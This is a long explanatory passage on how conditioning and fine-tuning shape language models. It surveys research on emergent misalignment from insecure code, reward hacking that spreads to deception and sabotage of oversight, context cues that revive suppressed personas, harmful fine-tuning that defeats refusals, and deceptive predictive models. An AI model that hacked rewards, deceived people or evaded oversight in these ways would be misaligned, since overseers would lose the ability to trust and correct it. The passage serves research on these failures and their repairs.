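Labelling and removing harmful text both depend on a classifier that can identify it. Maini and colleagues trained theirs on 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4. Minder and colleagues used the same classifier to select harmful documents, so they would also have missed any kinds of harmful text it fails to recognise. It flagged 27.6 billion tokens. If it caught 95% of the harmful text, it missed about 1.5 billion tokens, which went into the corpus as ordinary training text.

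Filters can also remove useful text by mistake. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred on the side of removing too much. Their stricter filter dropped every document with at least two terms from the list, which was 9.36% of documents in the final stage of pre-training. Their classifier would have kept nearly half of the dropped documents.

Stronger judges do not solve the problem automatically. Tan and colleagues use an existing assistant to rewrite the next 128 tokens of a training document and to choose among the original text, the rewrite and the new model's own attempts. In one set of experiments, this improved safety by 18.5% relative to standard pre-training. But their smaller judge at first preferred continuations that felt complete to ones that made more sense. Its safety training had used only passages on which another model gave the same verdict eight times out of eight, which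 leaves out the borderline cases where a judge is most likely to be wrong. The model they used for rewriting also refused to work on unsafe text until they trained it to.

Developers also have to decide which text to label, remove or add before they know what problems the finished model will have. Castillo and colleagues call this "pre-committing", and say a developer who later needs a different label has to restart training from the beginning. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 chips to train each of their models, and commercial models take far more. If adding text near the end of pre-training works well enough, developers can revise that text with much less computing.

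The largest models these teams pre-trained themselves had about 7 billion parameters and trained on roughly a sixtieth as many tokens as DeepSeek-V4. Greater scale could make the methods work better or worse. Minder and colleagues found that the advantage of early over late comments on the dilemmas grew from about 4 points in their smaller models to 19 in their larger ones, but Lu and colleagues' effect faded as the earlier training got longer. The evidence on reward fine-tuning is also limited. Lu and colleagues saw the same protection when they used rewards to teach their models to find greatest common divisors, but Tice and colleagues did not test reward fine-tuning, and Minder and colleagues leave open whether their persona would survive it.

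## Why asking for a good output does not guarantee one

Conditioning selects outputs associated with a mark of quality, such as a high score, a respected author's name or the words "correct answer". An output can have the mark without the quality, even if the model has learned its training distribution perfectly and conditions on it exactly. This is easiest to see in choices that depend partly on chance, where the mark and the quality are both numbers.

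### Good results from bad choices

Suppose a person chooses between a safe option that always pays 5 and a gamble that pays 10 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. The person picks each option half the time, and a model learns from the records. A user then asks the model for a choice with a return of 10. Only gambles returned 10 in the records, so the model gambles every time and earns 1 on average, when the safe option would have earned 5.

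More records would not help. The model has correctly predicted which choice comes before a return of 10, but the user wanted to know which choice gives the best returns.

Return-conditioned learning turns this kind of request into a training method. A developer labels records of behaviour with the total reward that followed, called the return, and trains a model to predict the next action from the situation and the return. Users then ask for a high return. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show that with unlimited data the model's choices follow

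π(a | s, g) = b(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

where s is the situation, a the action, g the requested return and b the behaviour in the records. In the example, b is 0.5 for the gamble, a gamble returns 10 with probability 0.1, and 5% of all records show a return of 10. The model therefore gambles with probability 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 1.

Asking for 5 would produce the safe choice, but sometimes no request makes the model reliably choose the best action. In a case adapted from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Action A succeeds 90% of the time but appears in only 10% of the records. Action B succeeds 10% of the time and makes up the other 90%. Successful records are then half A and half B, so a model asked for a return of 1 picks A half the time and averages 0.5, while always picking A would average 0.9. Asking for 0 makes the model pick B almost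 every time.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the method does nearly as well as requested if actions have almost fully predictable results, the requested return is common enough in the data, and the target falls as the model collects reward. Their bound on the shortfall is

shortfall ≤ ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

where ε is the chance that an action has an unexpected result, α is the smallest share of records with the requested return from any starting point, and H is the number of steps. If nothing is left to chance, the bound is zero.

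Even then, rare returns are hard to learn because the model needs enough records to learn from. In one fully predictable example with H steps, the number of records needed grows as 10 to the power H/2, which is ten billion for 20 steps. Methods that estimate the value of each step separately avoid this, since they can combine good steps from different records. Users also cannot overcome the limit by requesting a higher return. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that performance rose with the requested return up to about the best return in the data, then dropped sharply.

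Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, propose conditioning on average returns. Their method, ESPER, groups records so that a record's group reveals as little as possible about luck, then labels each record with its group's average return. In the example at the start of this section, every gamble, including the winning ones, would get the label 1, and every safe choice would get the label 5. A request for 5 would produce the safe choice.

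Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on a gambling task, Connect Four against a partly random opponent, and the puzzle game 2048. On a scale where 1 is the best possible average, ESPER scored 1.0, 0.99 and 0.81, while ordinary return conditioning scored −0.02, 0.80 and 0.57. ESPER depends on having enough comparable records to estimate an average outcome. Such an average is harder to estimate for text, where an investment tip or a political forecast may have only one recorded outcome.

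Reward fine-tuning handles the original gamble better because it raises the average reward. With β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the optimal model under a KL penalty favours the safe option by e⁵ to e¹, so it chooses that option 98.2% of the time. Reward-weighted regression instead weights each record by exp(r/β). This gives the rare payoff of 10 a weight of about 22,000, and the trained model gambles 93.7% of the time. Reward fine-tuning is therefore equivalent to conditioning only if the text alone determines the reward.

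### A model's own output as evidence

A related error can arise when a model's own output becomes part of its context. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert's choices, but not of what the expert knew, has to pick at random. But the opened box contained the prize in every record, so once the model has picked box 1, it predicts a prize there with certainty, although the true probability is one half.

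When the expert opens box 1, the choice is evidence that the prize is there. When the model opens it at random, the choice is evidence of nothing. If θ is the location of the prize, a the choice and o what the chooser then sees, the mistaken and correct updates are

mistaken: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

correct: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The correct update omits P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew the location would have made this choice, because the model set the action itself, written do(a), instead of observing it. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake of including this term self-delusion, and argue that asking for a goal can cause it too. For example, a user who conditions on winning the prize treats the wish as information about where the prize is.

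In a model's training text, a waiter who writes "The lentil soup contains no nuts" has usually checked the recipe. A model might write the same sentence by chance, then treat its own guess as evidence that the writer is a waiter who checked, and continue accordingly, perhaps by recommending the soup to someone with an allergy.

Ortega and colleagues note that the problem shrinks when the model can see what the expert saw, so putting the recipe in the prompt should help. They also show that training can teach a model to treat its own actions differently from observations. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not estimate how often current assistants make this mistake.

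### Marks of quality in text

Conditioning a model on a quality label in its training text can greatly improve its outputs and still leave most of them wrong. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 answers on a medical forum are correct, and that readers mark 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones as helpful. A model conditioned on "marked as helpful" is right 43% of the time (180 of 420 marked answers), compared with 20% for the forum as a whole.

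In 2021, Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced TruthfulQA, a test designed around false beliefs that many people repeat. One of its 817 questions is what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot, and a model that imitates the web may reply that they get arthritis. The best model at the time, a version of GPT-3 whose prompt encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful, perhaps because they were better at imitating popular mistakes.

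TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest. Kalai and colleagues note that later training has made models less likely to repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, and the ten benchmarks they reviewed in 2025 do not include TruthfulQA. Its questions have also been public for years, so a model may score well partly because it saw them in training.

Flaws in a prompt can lead a model to produce worse output, even when the user wants good output. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that OpenAI's Codex wrote worse code when the code in its prompt contained subtle bugs. The effect persisted when the prompt also told the model to write correct code, and it was stronger in larger models. A good predictor would tend to continue buggy code with more bugs, because bugs often occur together in real files.

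In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues give an example in which naming a research organisation in the prompt changed a model's answer. The change shows that the model responded to the name, but not that it gave its best answer. In effect, the model predicts what that organisation would be likely to publish. If the model could produce a better idea that nobody there would think of, an accurate prediction would leave it out. Other names may lead the model to imitate untrustworthy authors.

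### Why models guess

Benchmark scores are another imperfect mark of quality, because they can reward lucky guesses. Kalai and colleagues explain why pre-training produces many false statements, and suggest that this kind of scoring is why those statements survive later training. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even guessing a stranger's birthday, which earns about 1/365 of a point on average, scores better than admitting ignorance. Of the ten benchmarks Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth may score it below a fair answer that contains invented details.

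Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so the scores can encourage guessing even if nobody trains on the tests. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work published in *Nature*, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. It still has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

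Their remedy is to state the scoring rule in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), a model that is right with probability p should answer when

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) > 0

which simplifies to p > t. A threshold of 75% therefore corresponds to a penalty of 3 points, and a threshold of 90% to a penalty of 9.

Stating the rule helped, but models did not fully comply with it. Kalai and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with an equivalent rule that gave partial credit for abstaining. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at both 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than a model that always abstained. This means fewer than 75% of the answers they gave at the lower threshold were correct, and fewer than 90% at the higher one.

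The researchers also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced wrong answers but also lowered accuracy, which gives developers a reason not to use it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the score for every model at every penalty. With no penalty, the model used its two attempts to select the better answer instead of abstaining.

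Critics disagree about how much incentives explain. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that the incentive theory assumes models can represent facts and detect when they lack one, and argues that the real cause is the architecture. But models do have some information about their own uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues reproduce data showing that, before reinforcement learning, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right.

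*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a more general objection, a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match a computable standard of truth on every input. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system can avoid errors by saying "I don't know". Both can be true, because the proof limits what a model can answer correctly but does not require it to answer.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* also points to human approval as a source of error, because raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them. Changing the test scores would not solve this problem if developers still trained models on those ratings.

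*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes of hallucination, but do not separate the two empirically. It proposes doing so by comparing obscure but real cases with unanswerable ones. A model's ability is about the same in both, but an honest answer looks different.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a moderate reward for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. Wrong answers fell significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This is direct evidence that incentives, and not architecture alone, affect how often models guess, but it does not show that better incentives could remove every false answer.

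### The cost in variety

Selecting strongly for a sign of quality can also make outputs too similar, even when the sign is reliable. Distribution collapse in reward fine-tuning is the extreme case. The trade-off between quality and variety is easy to see in image generators, because users can adjust how strongly the condition applies.

A diffusion model makes an image by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), Ho and Salimans train one network to estimate the noise both with and without a condition, such as the label "dog". At each step, they combine the two estimates:

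ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε(z, c) − w · ε(z)

Here z is the noisy image, c is the condition, ε is the network's estimate of the noise and w is the guidance strength. Setting w to 0 gives ordinary conditioning. A larger w exaggerates the difference that the condition makes, so the model produces images roughly in proportion to

π(x) · π(c | x)^(1 + w)

This has the same form as the optimum of reward fine-tuning with a KL penalty, if the reward is log π(c | x) and 1/β = 1 + w.

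Suppose a typical portrait of a dog and an image of a dog half hidden by a curtain are equally likely without a condition. The label "dog" fits the portrait with probability 0.9 and the half-hidden dog with probability 0.3. Ordinary conditioning gives the half-hidden dog 25% of the output. With guidance at w = 3, the odds against it rise from 3:1 to 81:1, and its share falls to 1.2%. Both images show dogs, so the guidance has mainly removed an unusual but correct image.

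Ho and Salimans found the same trade-off in practice. Strong guidance scored best on a measure that favours clearly recognisable images, while weak guidance scored best on how closely the set of outputs resembles real images, including their variety. The right setting depends on whether a user wants one clear picture or a representative collection.

The similarity of assistants' answers is harder to measure. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that language models repeat themselves and give answers similar to other models'. In its best-known example, the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the responses formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

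Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the experiment with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses and a weaver in 13.6%, along with many rarer images. In 2,150 responses that the original researchers shared from a different set of models, a river appeared in 90.2% and a weaver in 3.3%. It was therefore wrong to describe the responses as two clusters, but most responses in both sets used a river. Responses about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

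*Artificial Hivemind* measured similarity by converting responses into vectors and counting pairs that scored above 0.8. Among pairs of responses to the same prompt, 61.2% did, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The study compared these with responses to unrelated prompts, which have almost nothing in common. Schaeffer and colleagues used a fairer comparison, responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, and found that between 20% and 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. The original figure is still higher, so some excess similarity remains.

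Neither study shows whether models' responses are less varied than people's. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses through crowdsourcing but discarded them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Without a human comparison, it is also unclear how much of the sameness comes from fine-tuning and how much from the training text.

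Asking a model for originality can make its responses score as more varied without clearly producing more ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of a prompt, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five raised a measure of how many independent directions the responses varied in, and the poet prompt raised it from 43.7 to 120.2 across the pooled responses. Among the responses that a language model could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. However, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant, and about twice as many responses could not be classified.

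## What fine-tuning teaches beyond its examples, and how it wears off

A reward can measure exactly what developers want on the training prompts and still teach the model something else. Jermyn's example is a model fine-tuned to write text that people rate as positive. If reward fine-tuning works like a Bayesian update, the ratings are evidence that positive text is more common than the pre-training data suggested. At least two explanations fit this evidence. People may be kinder than the pre-training data suggested, or the law may restrict what anyone can record. Both explanations predict cheerful restaurant reviews. But in stories about strangers, the first makes kindness more likely, while the second may make it less likely, because a society that censors unhappy text probably has little social trust.

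More reviews would not settle which explanation the model adopts. Suppose the model starts with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the first explanation. If 90% of reviews are positive under both explanations, the odds will still be 3 to 1 after a million reviews. If strangers return a lost wallet in 80% of stories under the first explanation and 20% under the second, the model will have them return it in 65% of stories. A model that settled on a single explanation would have them return it in either 80% or 20% of stories, and nobody could tell which by rating its restaurant reviews.

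Any finite set of examples or rewards fits many conditions, which produce the same behaviour on the training prompts but different behaviour on others. Training settles on one of these conditions or a mixture of them. Developers can see the examples and the model's outputs on the prompts they try, but not the condition itself. Good behaviour in training therefore does not show that the model has learned the intended condition.

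This argument does not establish how often training goes wrong. Training may usually favour conditions that people would also find natural, and developers can rule out some alternatives by testing the model on other kinds of prompts. Experiments give a better idea of the risk.

### Insecure code and unrelated answers

The best-known example is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. According to a follow-up paper, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

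The rate of misaligned answers depended on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, cites misaligned answers on 20% of samples for eight selected questions and 6% for a set of 48 fixed in advance. When the researchers changed the prompts to resemble a coding task, the rate for the eight questions rose from 20% to 65%.

Betley and colleagues also trained two comparison models, one on secure code written for the same requests and the other on the same insecure code, but with users requesting it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither became broadly misaligned on the standard questions. The insecure code was identical whether or not users gave a legitimate purpose, so the difference must have come from what the request implied about the person or system answering it.

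*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. A GPT-4o model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Human-written training data had a weaker effect, and produced broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

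Broad misalignment also appeared when Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate answers. A reward carries far less information than a written example, so they infer that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has an internal representation of it.

Screening fine-tuning data for harmful content would not catch every dataset that causes misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. This caused some misalignment, although none of the answers were harmful.

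Misalignment rates from different studies are hard to compare. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its misalignment rate from 0% to 40.7%. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that using a different judge or threshold on the same outputs changes such rates substantially, and that the rates do not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

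Narrow fine-tuning also misaligns a model more on some questions than on others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before the fine-tuning could be used to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. This might help developers decide what to test. They also varied the learning schedule to look for a better-aligned model that fitted the training examples equally well, but found no strong case of one.

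### Personas as an explanation

Researchers still disagree about why the effects of such narrow training spread. Nadaf contrasts two explanations. In the first, bad examples are evidence about their author. Training on them shifts the model's estimate of what kind of author it is imitating, which affects its answers on every subject. In the second, the spread is a by-product of optimisation, because some parameter changes that help with the narrow task also affect unrelated behaviour.

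The first account resembles the mixture formula for prompts, except that the evidence changes the model's parameters instead of its context. It also fits the persona selection model, because a character who writes insecure code for unsuspecting users may well give bad medical advice too.

Wang and colleagues looked for such a persona inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, some of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Out of 2.1 million features, they found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective, which they called a "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. A "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some o3-mini models that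 had been rewarded for bad answers.

Nadaf tested whether the relevant structure exists before harmful training begins. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process the same response twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. The difference in the model's internal activity followed similar directions across four unrelated subject areas. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while blocking random directions made no difference. Adding the reckless-versus-cautious directions to the original model raised its rate of misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%.

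Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects also caused more misalignment than the separate effects could explain. The first account predicts this, since bad advice on four subjects is better evidence of a bad adviser than bad advice on one. Nadaf's results from training on code fit less well. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and models trained on the same code with a request that gave an educational reason for it did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, so Nadaf did not reproduce the contrast that Betley and colleagues found. These results come from one researcher and one model with 14 billion parameters.

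Blocking the persona directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so it is not yet a practical remedy. Steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's internal activity while it generates text, has worked only partly. In the Llama experiment, steering towards honesty lowered the misalignment rate from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the method.

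### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

Training on deliberately bad answers is unusual, but reward hacking can happen in ordinary training. A model hacks its reward when it exploits a flaw in the scoring, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. The reward then doesn't match the intended condition, and the model may also generalise from the cheating.

MacDiarmid and colleagues studied this at Anthropic in 2025, using the company's production reinforcement learning environments. According to Dubiński and colleagues, models that learned to hack their rewards also became misaligned in other ways. Further training on human feedback removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task instead of answering a question.

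In OpenAI's experiments, the effects of reward hacking also went beyond the cheating itself, but they were milder. Wang and colleagues report that reward hacking on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not cause broad misalignment. The Anthropic result also shows why developers should not judge a repair only on prompts like those used to make it.

### Naming the unwanted trait during training

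If a model learns too much from fine-tuning because the examples are surprising, a developer can supply context that accounts for them. In inoculation prompting, the developer gives every training example a system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, fine-tunes as usual, then leaves the prompt out when people use the model.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. When the training prompt was about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish and almost never wrote entirely in capitals.

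The training loss helps explain the result. Suppose a model gives a Spanish reply a probability of 0.02 without the prompt and 0.8 with it. The corresponding losses are 3.91 and 0.22, so making Spanish more likely can reduce the loss much less when the prompt is present. Without the prompt, training can reduce the loss by making the model speak Spanish everywhere. The method resembles the "bad" labels that Korbak and colleagues used in pre-training, which also signalled when to expect unwanted text.

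The same approach reduced emergent misalignment. Models fine-tuned on insecure code, reward hacking or unusual tastes gave far fewer misaligned answers in ordinary use when they were trained with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The inoculated models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset, such as writing insecure code. A prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code also reduced emergent misalignment, but a very similar prompt that didn't mention the errors failed to do so.

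Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning by telling the model in the prompt that reward hacking was acceptable, which made hacking weaker evidence of a bad character. Dubiński and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and colleagues' finding that this cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and note that Anthropic has begun to use inoculation prompting in training Claude.

### Cues that bring the behaviour back

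Inoculation can leave a model that misbehaves only in certain contexts, which Dubiński and colleagues call conditional misalignment. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, along with many harmless examples. When asked its name in the answer format used in training, a model trained without inoculation claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculated models almost never did so without a system prompt, but nearly always did when given the inoculation prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character".

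A user might never write that exact sentence, but other prompts also brought the persona back in some models. These included "When roleplaying, be funny!" and "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite of the inoculation prompt. Results varied widely between training runs, and with a different inoculation prompt, far fewer prompts triggered the persona. In a separate experiment with insecure code, even the system prompt "You are a truthful assistant" could make inoculated models give misaligned answers.

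Training conditions affect how serious the problem is. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using a system prompt that asked for them. When given the same prompt after training, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the false answers, and 11.6% of the time if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped, lowering a similar rate in DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4% to 3.1%. Reinforcement learning at Anthropic trains models on their own answers and includes written reasoning, which may be why inoculation worked better there.

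*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a new token meant to mark a "quarantine" context. No user would type this token by accident, as they might an English sentence, but three test prompts without it still increased misalignment. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that prompts which bring back more of the suppressed behaviour produce internal activity closer to that of the inoculation context. This could help developers search for triggers, at least when they know the inoculation prompt.

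Mixing bad data with good data has a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a prompt about being bored on a road trip was changed to be about a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Another GPT-4o model, trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversations, gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 25.0% of the time when a system prompt asked for answers as a Python string.

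Training on harmless examples after the bad data works better. Wang and colleagues report that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 and got the rate of misalignment close to zero on ordinary prompts, but with the Python system prompt it was 0.41%, about ten times as high. This is a large improvement, but a model can still pass the standard tests with some misalignment present. A developer who does not know which examples caused it is unlikely to guess the cue that reveals it.

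### Safety lost in later training

Fine-tuning can also undo a condition that an earlier stage taught correctly. The risk extends beyond models with public weights, because companies also let customers fine-tune commercial models on their own data. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken safety training even when the new examples are harmless, a result that An, Yang and colleagues (2026) cite in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*.

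The loss is not inevitable. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to sort news articles by topic. With 5,000 harmless examples, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on HarmBench, a standard safety test, rose only from 7.0% to 8.0%. When 250 of the 5,000 examples were harmful, it rose to 93.0%. For this model, at least, the harmful examples did far more damage than the news task.

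One explanation for why a model becomes less safe after further training is that it drifts back towards its pre-trained distribution. Safety training uses far less data than pre-training, so later training may disturb its effects first. Consistent with this, Lu and colleagues found that the last text in pre-training affected how many refusals survived later training.

Drift alone cannot explain the effect of harmful examples. On another test, JailbreakBench, Wang, Shi and colleagues found that 33.5% of harmful requests succeeded on the Qwen base model, before any safety training. The rate was 3.0% for the safety-trained version, and between 52.0% and 53.5% after fine-tuning with 10% harmful data. If the measurements are comparable, the harmful examples made the model much more likely to comply with harmful requests than the base model was.

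### Refusals that depend on a few words

Later work by Qi and colleagues suggests why safety training can be so fragile. They found that it mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment. For example, a model may learn to begin its answer to a dangerous request with "I cannot" without learning much about how to stop once it has begun to comply.

Suppose that a base model opens its reply to harmful requests with a refusal 20% of the time. After safety training it does so 99% of the time, and everything that follows each kind of opening stays the same. The KL divergence between the two distributions is

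0.99 · log(0.99/0.20) + 0.01 · log(0.01/0.80) = 1.54

whatever the length of the response. A KL penalty therefore charges little for this change, even though it makes refusal almost certain. Only about ten in every 1,000 sampled responses would begin any other way, so reward training would also get few chances to correct what comes next. Later training that changes the opening words could then restore the old behaviour.

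Wang, Shi and colleagues found that a few common words had a large effect on safety. They compared the Qwen base model with its safety-trained version and selected the 50 tokens whose probability had risen most in replies to harmful requests. The top ten included "I", "cannot" and "provide". Making these tokens more likely at every step cut the base model's success rate on harmful requests from 33.5% to 0.5%, while blocking them raised it to 41.5%. Doing the same with random tokens had almost no effect. The test measured only harm, so some of the safer replies may have been unhelpful or garbled.

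### Repairs that protect earlier training

The simplest repair is to include some refusals in the new training data. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B on 20,000 general instructions and scored its replies to harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful). The average score was 2.37 with no refusals in the data, 1.48 with 150 chosen at random, and 1.19 with 150 chosen to cover many kinds of harm. With 1,000 refusals the average fell to about 0.5, but adding too many made models refuse harmless requests.

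A developer can instead change the fine-tuning objective. Qi and colleagues proposed limiting how much fine-tuning changes the first few tokens of each response. PACT, developed by Wang, Shi and colleagues, applies a KL penalty to the 50 safety tokens and leaves the others mostly free to change. On the news task, the success rates of harmful requests on HarmBench were as follows.

| Share of harmful training data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Qi and colleagues' method | PACT |
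|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0% | 7.5% | 6.0% |
| 5% | 93.0% | 42.0% | 9.0% |
| 10% | 95.0% | 45.5% | 13.5% |

When 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, PACT classified 89.1% of articles correctly, compared with 89.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. It was less effective at blocking harmful requests when the main task was school mathematics, where 29.5% of them still succeeded.

Most of PACT's advantage came from changing the input to the safety-trained reference model. An ordinary KL penalty over the whole vocabulary left the success rate at 73.0% on the news task. Restricting the penalty to the safety tokens lowered the rate to 69.0%, and giving more weight to the most important tokens lowered it to 51.5%. The reference model also predicts from context, so a harmful request followed by the start of a harmful answer weakens its tendency to refuse. Wang, Shi and colleagues therefore blended in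 the predictions it makes without the request, which lowered the success rate to 10.5%.

Protecting the opening words is less useful if the harmful material comes later. An and colleagues studied training examples that contain harmful content within an otherwise useful exercise, and found that filters for harmful examples missed much more of this content when it was hidden this way. Their method compares the predictions of a safety-trained model with those of a deliberately misaligned one. Where the misaligned model gives a token a much higher probability, the model being fine-tuned learns almost nothing from that token. They report that this preserved safety even with hidden harmful content, although it depends on the misaligned model recognising the kind of harm involved.

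These repairs suit a company that runs the fine-tuning itself. Someone who downloads a model's weights can simply leave them out.

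## Conditioning on what can be observed, not on what is true

The repairs in the previous section work only if a person or a program can tell a harmful answer from a harmless one. When neither can, developers can't write good examples of the output or reward it reliably. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues address this situation by asking whether a developer could get advanced research from a language model by choosing whose research the model predicts.

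### Predicting people at their best

The proposal starts with a base model that predicts text very well. The developer conditions it on circumstances in which capable people would have done the work the developer wants, such as a research team starting a project, then asks for the report that the team publishes a year later. To predict the report well, the model has to infer what the team would have discovered. The paper's running example is research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Less ambitious conditions might also be useful. A developer could condition a model that imitates one researcher on that person being well rested and in a good mood, and repeatedly get the kind of work the researcher does on their best days.

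Hubinger and colleagues think this is comparatively safe for several reasons. They expect even unusual people to write fairly safe things, and the model is predicting what people would write. Prediction is also a simple goal. A model that already has a detailed picture of the world needs very little extra information to represent "predict the next token", but much more to represent "satisfy human preferences". They think training is more likely to produce a deceptive system when the intended goal is complex, because a system with a simple goal of its own may then be easier for training to find than one with the intended goal. Next-token prediction also doesn't directly reward long-term planning, which a deceptive system would need.

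A conditioned predictor also returns likely outcomes instead of extreme ones. According to *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, a predictor asked for a lot of paperclips would describe someone buying them from a shop, not a machine that turns everything into paperclips.

These reasons favor a predictor over other systems, but they don't prove that it is safe. Hubinger and colleagues call careful conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman abilities from language models, and say that it stops working at higher levels. They also concede that nobody can check the prediction against real writing, because the predicted researchers don't exist, and that this would give a deceptive model more freedom to write text that serves its own goals.

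### Cameras and observation conditionals

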